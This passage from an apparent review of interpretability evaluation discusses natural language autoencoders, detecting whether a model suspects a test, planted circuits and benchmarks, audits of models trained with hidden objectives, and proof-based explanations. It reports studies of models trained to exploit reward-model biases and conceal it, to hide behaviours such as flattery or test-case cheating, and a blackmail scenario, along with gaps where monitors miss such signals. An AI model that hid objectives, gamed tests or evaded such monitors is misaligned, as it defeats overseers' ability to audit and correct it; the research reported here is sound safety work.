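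The experiment used one small, older model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's own setup for that model. The NLA for Opus 4.6 is much more accurate. Of its claims about a text's theme, 64% were true, as were 28% of its claims about particular people or things and 24% of its claims about details. Different models judged the claims in the two studies, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Yet the Opus NLA had an FVE of 0.61, lower than both of the Qwen NLAs. This doesn't make it worse at its task, because each FVE concerns a different model's activations. But it does mean that nobody can judge the accuracy of an NLA's claims from its FVE.

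A claim that is false of the text may still be true of the activation. The user who got an answer in Russian had written in English, so "the user is a Russian speaker" might have been false of the user but true of what the model represented. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it, and treats how the model later uses the activation as a separate question. The experiment on false examples can't show how many of the claims were wrong about the activation. But most of the errors are invented quotations and misplaced details, and it would be odd to treat them all as accurate reports of a mistaken model.

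### Telling a true account from a close rival

Descriptions with many errors might still help someone choosing between two accounts of a model. Denamganaï tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with 96 real conversations and on Gemma-3-12B with 93. A language model wrote a short, true account of each conversation, then wrote fluent rival accounts by changing one or two claims. Various monitors ranked the accounts using either the NLA's description, the activation itself or the full conversation.

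Some false accounts look suspicious without any evidence, so Denamganaï compared how well each monitor did with the right evidence and with evidence from the wrong conversation. A gain of 0% means the right evidence made no difference, and 100% means a perfect ranking.

Monitors that used the NLA were good at identifying which conversation an account described, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. They were much worse at telling the true account from close rivals. A language model that read the NLA's description gained 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself.

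One would expect this pattern from the training, which rewards the verbaliser for describing one activation well enough to rebuild it and never requires it to rule out a similar but false description. A private code between the verbaliser and its reconstructor doesn't seem to be the cause, because a reconstructor that had never trained with Qwen's verbaliser did at least as well as the one that had. For Gemma, the original reconstructor had an advantage on some tests, but even on those it separated the accounts poorly.

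These accounts concern facts that anyone can check by reading the conversation, without an NLA. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether the descriptions reveal if a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer, which can't be settled by reading the conversation. Running the model again without the hint showed whether it had. A linear probe could find this information in the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read them recovered little of the information. So the verbaliser left out a fact about the model's own processing that the activation contained.

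The result may not hold for larger NLAs, and descriptions do sometimes reveal what a model conceals. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word. They gave the verbaliser the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model, and the resulting text contained the secret word for most models. Further training on such differences improved the results on models not used in that training. However, the test only checks whether the text identifies the secret word, not whether it explains what the state holding that word does.

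### Does the model suspect a test?

Anthropic most wants NLAs for cases where a model's words may not reveal what is happening inside it. Safety tests are an example, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. In one simulation, Claude learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that it could blackmail the engineer. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and did not mention a test, but the NLA's text described the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

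Nobody can observe directly whether the model suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed conditions that ought to affect its suspicion and checked whether the NLA's output changed accordingly. For each transcript, they took descriptions from 50 random tokens of the model's response and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grader found a reference to testing in any of them. They made three comparisons:

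- **Tests and real use.** The measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, or 4%. It exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic gives a figure of 26% for a popular set of coding problems, against less than 1% for real conversations on its website.
- **Steering.** The researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt announcing a test and on a matched prompt without the announcement. Adding this difference raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
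- **Realism.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. The measure fell or stayed level on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Šekrst and Geld reply that these comparisons show only that some state differs between tests and real use. The state might instead represent the artificial style of the prompts or the format of a benchmark, and would then respond to the same changes. The evidence therefore does not establish that the state is the model's belief that it is being tested.

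This is right about the first and third comparisons. The steering result is harder to explain by formatting, because the direction came from a prompt that announced a test. But the direction might represent testing as a topic rather than a belief that the model is being tested. Both coding transcripts that the measure flagged were conversations about designing evaluations, where references to testing are accurate and don't imply suspicion.

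The measure can also miss suspicion. On the blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA measure detected awareness. Sampling only 50 tokens from a long response probably explains part of this, but even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure to compare sets of transcripts, and warn against reading 20% as the model's degree of belief.

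Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for preferring the NLA to asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. A model that can read the whole transcript might work out something it had not considered at the time, and it might also lie. The verbaliser receives only one activation and is rewarded for describing it fully. Šekrst and Geld answer that a full encoding would identify the state completely but would not establish what the state does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also concede that the verbaliser, being a language model, may infer more than the activation contains.

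Anthropic advises looking for recurring themes and confirming them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld think this advice is sound in just the cases where it is least needed. Researchers could confirm the Russian answers by looking at training data, and the rhyme by steering. For a hidden objective or deliberate deception in a deployed model, there may be no independent record to check. Auditors have used NLAs to uncover an objective that researchers had planted in a model, but nobody knows in advance what hidden objective a deployed model might have.

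### Three conditions for accepting a description

Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions that a description should meet before anyone treats it as evidence about what a state does.

The first requirement is independence: some claims must be tested in a way that could refute them and that the verbaliser could not have adapted to in training. One suggested test is an automated version of the rhyme experiment. A program edits the clause about the state's role and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If the estimate doesn't change, the score gives the clause no support, and the program marks it as unverified. If the estimate changes, the program adds the difference between the two estimates to the model's activation and checks whether the model behaves as the clause implies.

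This would take much less work than tracing a circuit for every prompt. But the rhyme edit worked only about half the time even in a favourable case, so a failure would not show that the clause was false. A success could also come from pushing the model into a state it doesn't normally enter, as with any intervention of this kind. The check would be most useful for discarding clauses that have no effect on the reconstruction.

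The second condition is reference. An activation helps cause the sentence that the verbaliser writes, but so do the fixed prompt, Claude's examples and the penalty on changes of style. A state can help cause a sentence that describes it incorrectly. Šekrst and Geld want NLAs to report identifying and characterising claims separately, so that readers can see which ones the reconstruction score supports. Someone would have to sort the claims, and sentences about plans or suspicions will often belong partly in both groups.

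The third condition is that the standard of evidence should rise with how serious a mistake would be. A published error rate is enough for a researcher looking for ideas, but a characterisation in an official audit should first have passed an intervention test. Šekrst and Geld propose treating the error rate for claims about the text as the minimum error rate for claims about the model's processing. This is a sensible precaution, but they have no data comparing the two rates, and a verbaliser could in principle be better at one kind of claim than the other.

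### Monitoring with text

Lindsey explains why Anthropic's interpretability team is nevertheless investing in methods that read activations. In its priorities statement of December 2026, the team warns that people may become less able to catch problems by reading what models write, because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Investigations of real incidents also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

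Lindsey says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving manageable. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

Under Šekrst and Geld's third condition, this use is reasonable when a monitor raises an alert, because the alert starts an investigation that can test the description in other ways. They worry more about a regulator who treats the absence of a suspicious description as proof that nothing is wrong. If the verbaliser leaves out what matters, as it did with the hints, the monitor raises no alert and nobody investigates.

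## How do methods perform where the correct explanation is known or can be proved?

Researchers can test an explanation method by building a network whose workings or objective they choose in advance, then comparing the method's answer with what they chose. For a deployed model, there may be no independent record to check an explanation against.

### Programs compiled into networks

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The compiler sets the weights without any training, so the program is the correct explanation of the network.

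One program reads a string of letters and reports what share of them so far are "x". After "xacx" the answer is 2 out of 4. In the network compiled from this program, one layer marks each letter as "x" or not, and an attention head then averages the marks up to the current position. The network also has two layers that do nothing, because its design requires attention layers and ordinary layers to alternate. A correct circuit contains the marking layer and the averaging head and leaves out the two idle layers.

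Lindner and colleagues offered such networks as test cases for other people's methods, but concede that they are not necessarily realistic. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of the weights and activations are zero, and that each variable has its own directions, so there is no superposition. A method could do well on these networks by picking out whatever isn't zero, which would not work on a network trained on data.

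### Training a circuit into a network

Gupta and colleagues therefore train new networks to contain a chosen circuit. They assign each step of the circuit to a component of the network and then train for three things at once:

1. The network must give the right outputs.
2. When they swap a component's activation for its value on another input, the output must change as it would if they made the same swap in the circuit.
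3. When they swap a component that has no place in the circuit, the output must stay the same.

An earlier method used only the first two requirements. Networks trained that way could pass every swap while components outside the circuit performed part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues added the third requirement and trained each of their 16 main networks until it met both swap requirements every time on new inputs. The full collection has 86 small networks, one of which contains a simplified version of the circuit for "Mary" and "John".

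A circuit-finding method scores each connection in the network by importance. The usual measure of success, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the planted circuit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one from outside it. A perfect method has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has one of 0.5.

ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, performed best on the 16 main networks. It clearly beat subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over the components, although an earlier comparison on circuits that people had worked out by hand did not show which of the two was better. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of an intervention instead of carrying it out, did poorly. EAP-IG, a variant that averages several gradients, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

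Gupta and colleagues note that their planted circuits may not be completely correct, because some components outside the circuits affected the output when the team set them to zero instead of swapping their values. However, many researchers consider setting values to zero unreliable.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, combined one planted network with four ordinary language models, so that people could compare methods on the same tasks. Part of the benchmark is about finding circuits. For the ordinary models nobody knows the right circuit, so the score depends on behaviour:

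*f*(*C*) = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)]

Here *m* measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to another, *N* is the whole network, *C* is the network with everything outside the circuit replaced, and ∅ is the network with everything replaced. *f* is 1 when the circuit has the same preference as the whole network. Mueller and colleagues compute *f* for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and report the average distance of *f* from 1.

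The planted network and GPT-2 Small both perform the task with "Mary" and "John", and the two kinds of score give very different pictures of some methods:

| Method | Finding the planted circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | Distance from GPT-2's behaviour (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching every connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG (the version that works on activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 |
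| Information flow routes, which compares activations without intervening | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Patching every connection gave the best circuits for GPT-2 but did worse than random scores at finding the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. The comparison of routes did about as well as EAP on the planted circuit but far worse on GPT-2. The two columns come from different networks, so we can't tell from the table whether the networks or the scores cause the disagreement. Computing the behavioural score on the planted network too would help to settle this.

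The other part of the benchmark tests methods for finding a single variable inside a model, and here nobody built the variable into the model. For addition, Mueller and colleagues propose that the model carries the 1, as people do at school. In 17 + 25 the carry is 1, and in 30 + 47 it is 0. If they copy the carry from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to make such swaps work, succeeded in 54% of cases with Llama 3.1, averaged over layers, and in 65% at the best layer.

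A score of 65% could mean that the method failed to find the carry or that Llama doesn't use one, like Claude when it adds 36 and 59 in Anthropic's example. Testing the method on a model deliberately built to use a carry would remove this ambiguity.

Comparisons between methods are safer, because every method is tested on the same hypothesis. Using school science questions, Mueller and colleagues looked for the state in Llama that records the position of the right answer. Distributed alignment search scored 74%, a selection of ordinary neurons 69% and a selection of sparse autoencoder directions 55%. They conclude that the autoencoders' directions are no better than the model's own neurons.

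*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a later competition on the same benchmark, the best new circuit methods combined several existing ones or filtered out components whose effects were unstable. For finding variables, non-linear maps brought substantial improvements. That result should be interpreted carefully, because Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps matched an algorithm even to random networks, though they failed on unfamiliar names. The benchmark has some protection against such matches, since its private test for the "Mary" and "John" task uses names that don't appear in the public data.

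### A model with a hidden objective

Researchers can plant behaviors as well as circuits. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in its reward model, a second model that scores answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5 to test NLAs.

In the first stage of training, the model was trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others are dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

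An auditing agent, itself a language model, then questioned this model and wrote a report. To succeed, the agent had to find the root cause, namely that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. Noticing the chocolate was not enough. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied which tools the agent had and whether it could search the training data:

- **No training data.** Agents with the NLA could find the root cause, which earlier tools had not reliably achieved. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, saw chocolate in it, and found an NLA description that called this a known reward-model bias.
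- **All the training data.** Agents with the NLA succeeded more often than agents without it.
- **Only the data from the first stage.** Searching the documents worked well by itself, and the NLA added nothing. These agents did better than agents with all the data, who mostly searched the later data because they expected the problem to come from there.

The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any of these conditions. It had directions for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on data that included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both of their tools on general text without those documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on them.

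This is better evidence for NLAs than a reconstruction score, because the descriptions led agents to an answer the researchers already knew. It doesn't show that most of the descriptions were true, since an agent can succeed by following one good clue among many false ones. The NLA also didn't help agents find many more of the individual habits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues placed it at a layer where earlier research had located the idea of reward-model bias. Descriptions from NLAs at a later layer mentioned particular biases but never the general idea, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

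### Fifty-six models to audit

Testing tools on one planted objective can't show which of them work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, others subtly favour Russia's interests, and others give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They taught each behaviour either through example conversations or through documents that describe the model as behaving that way, and combined each method with two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave four models per behaviour.

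An agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any guess matched the planted behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used another model to write many varied prompts. One of these tools, which had the audited model continue raw text outside the chat format, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

Tools that read or change activations helped less. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. One tool, which pushed activations in a direction associated with honesty, cut overall success to 22.3%. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads.

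The activation tools did well in some cases. On one model, the agent found a hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary conversation, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two prompt-writing tools.

The success rate depends on both the tool's information and the agent's ability to form a hypothesis from it, so a low rate doesn't mean that the tool gives false information. Some models cheated on programming problems by writing code that only handled the test cases. The autoencoder correctly showed directions for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents kept asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. A more capable agent might get more from the same tool.

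### Are planted answers too easy?

Mechanisms that researchers plant may be tidier than those a network learns by itself, so a method that finds the first kind may miss the second. AuditBench gives some reason for this concern. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that the narrow training used to plant behaviours changes a small and readable part of a model's internal states. Their own results also depended heavily on how they planted a behaviour. Averaged over tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group is most like a model that has developed a bad objective without anyone intending it.

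Gupta and colleagues reply that tests on simple networks can still rule methods out. If a method can't recover the circuit in a tiny network that does only one thing, it won't give faithful results on the largest language models. On this view, passing such a test would be only weak evidence that a method works on larger models.

This argument is good as long as the planted network is easier in the respect that matters, which is not always so. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap worked. They think this may explain why EAP, which relies on gradients, did so badly. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, EAP did well on both the planted network and GPT-2, so its earlier failure may be due to how Gupta and colleagues planted the circuits.

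The sparse autoencoder's failure in the reward-model audit is more informative. The autoencoder had no direction for reward-model bias because its training text hardly covered the subject. The same problem would arise with a deployed model, because an auditor who doesn't know what is hidden in the model can't choose training text that covers it.

### Proving that a mechanism works

A proposed mechanism may help prove something about a model even when nobody planted a mechanism in it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

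Gross and colleagues studied the weights to work out how the networks do this. A single attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1. If the input contains 63, 62 and two small numbers, 63 gets roughly 77% of the attention and 62 gets nearly all the rest. Even if the other three numbers are all 62, the 63 gets about 53%. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of inputs.

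This explanation rests on observation, and so far it is no better supported than any other circuit. Gross and colleagues test it by using it to prove that the network's accuracy is at least some number *b*. They first prove that, for any network of this design, whatever its weights, a certain calculation on the weights never gives a result above the network's true accuracy. They then run that calculation on one particular network to get *b*.

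The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ inputs, nearly 17 million, and count the right answers, which requires no explanation of how the network works. An explanation lets us check fewer cases. One example is the input 40, 5, 12, 30. Because attention produces a weighted average, the network must be right on this input if it is right on all the simpler inputs that contain only 40, 30 and one other number, such as 40, 5, 5, 30 and 40, 12, 12, 30. The proof then has to cover only combinations of three values, at most 64³, or 262,144. It can ignore the order of the numbers by assuming the worst order each time.

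A still shorter proof uses the fact that the attention a number gets hardly depends on which number comes last. It works through pairs of values instead of triples, and assumes the worst about everything it doesn't examine:

| What the proof uses | Approximate number of arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the mechanism | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Attention averages, and order hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
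| Attention also hardly depends on the last number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but with a cruder way of adding up the parts | 2 million | 34.9% |

The proofs in the last two rows are about the same length, but one gives twice the guarantee because it draws on a better understanding of the network. The cruder proof finds the worst case for each part separately, even when those worst cases require the same number to have two different values. The better proof uses the fact that some parts hardly vary with certain numbers.

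Gross and colleagues found a similar pattern in a comparison of 151 networks. Some of their proofs replace the attention calculation with the rule that larger numbers get more attention. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher when the network followed that rule more closely. This suggests that the guarantee measures how faithful the explanation is.

A wrong explanation can get a high score on tests by intervention, but it can't lead to a false guarantee in a proof, though the guarantee may be useless, such as "at least 0%". Proof is also stricter than Redwood Research's causal scrubbing, which replaces the unexplained parts of a network with values from random inputs. A proof must hold even if those parts take the most damaging values possible.

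Checking every input gives the best guarantee but explains nothing, so a proof's guarantee and length have to be considered together when judging how much understanding it shows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared compact proofs with three other approaches, including sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis, and consider the proofs promising because they take account of many of the qualities a good explanation should have. But a short proof doesn't make an explanation unique, and Gross and colleagues say their proofs led to no fundamentally new insight into the network.

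### When proof is too strict

The main obstacle is that a guarantee has to allow for small errors adding up. In the network that finds the largest number, the rule for attention comes from multiplying several tables of weights. Replacing the final product with a simple rule causes only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each table before multiplying, the worst possible combination of errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They had no short description of why the errors don't build up in practice.

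If this happens in a network with one layer, it will probably be worse in a network with a hundred. Gupta and colleagues' point about failure on easy cases also applies to proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work, draws that conclusion in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. ARC considers proofs about large networks unworkable in the long run, because a proof must allow for every way the parts could interact, including ways that have nothing to do with the behaviour.

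ARC proposes a weaker standard, the heuristic explanation, which gives a best estimate instead of a guarantee. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but a tenth is the sensible estimate unless somebody finds a pattern. A heuristic explanation of a network is likewise based on the assumption that the parts have no special relationship except where someone has pointed one out. For the network that finds the largest number, ARC reports that this kind of estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

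To grade such explanations, ARC counts surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term grows with the number of unexplained coincidences in the explanation, and plays the part of a proof's length. The second corresponds to the weakness of its guarantee. ARC's example is a circuit of simple logic gates with eight true-or-false inputs, which outputs "true" for all 256 combinations:

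- With no explanation, each output is like a coin toss, so the total is 256 bits.
- Someone notices that the last gate is an "or" gate, which outputs "true" three times in four on random inputs. Noticing this costs 1 bit, and 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106 bits of surprise remain, for a total of about 107.
- Someone notices that the lower half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the upper half. One of the two must always be true, so no surprise remains. Describing the whole pattern costs 23 bits.

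This offers an answer to the old problem that a table can reproduce a model's outputs without explaining them. A table of the parity network's 10,000 outputs leaves no surprise in the outputs, but each entry is a separate coincidence, so the table adds about as much surprise as it removes. A short mechanism that predicts the same outputs has a much lower total surprise. ARC accepts a table as an explanation only if nothing with a lower total exists, which may be true when a network has simply memorised facts.

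Under the weaker standard, someone may overturn the estimate by finding a new pattern. ARC hopes to make its conclusions robust by searching thoroughly for structure. For a person who needs to know that a hiring model never uses an applicant's sex, such an estimate gives less assurance than a proof would, but more than anyone can currently prove about a large model.

ARC's later work also drops the requirement that people be able to read the explanation. In *Competing with sampling*, the explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm uses it to estimate how the network behaves on average. ARC proposes that this estimate should be at least as good as one from running the network on random inputs. ARC eventually wants to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until that estimate is acceptably small.

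*Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, suggests that the standard could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. The talk reports that the team has moved to theoretical work on simple networks with random weights. An estimator that starts by assuming no structure must give accurate estimates for these networks too.
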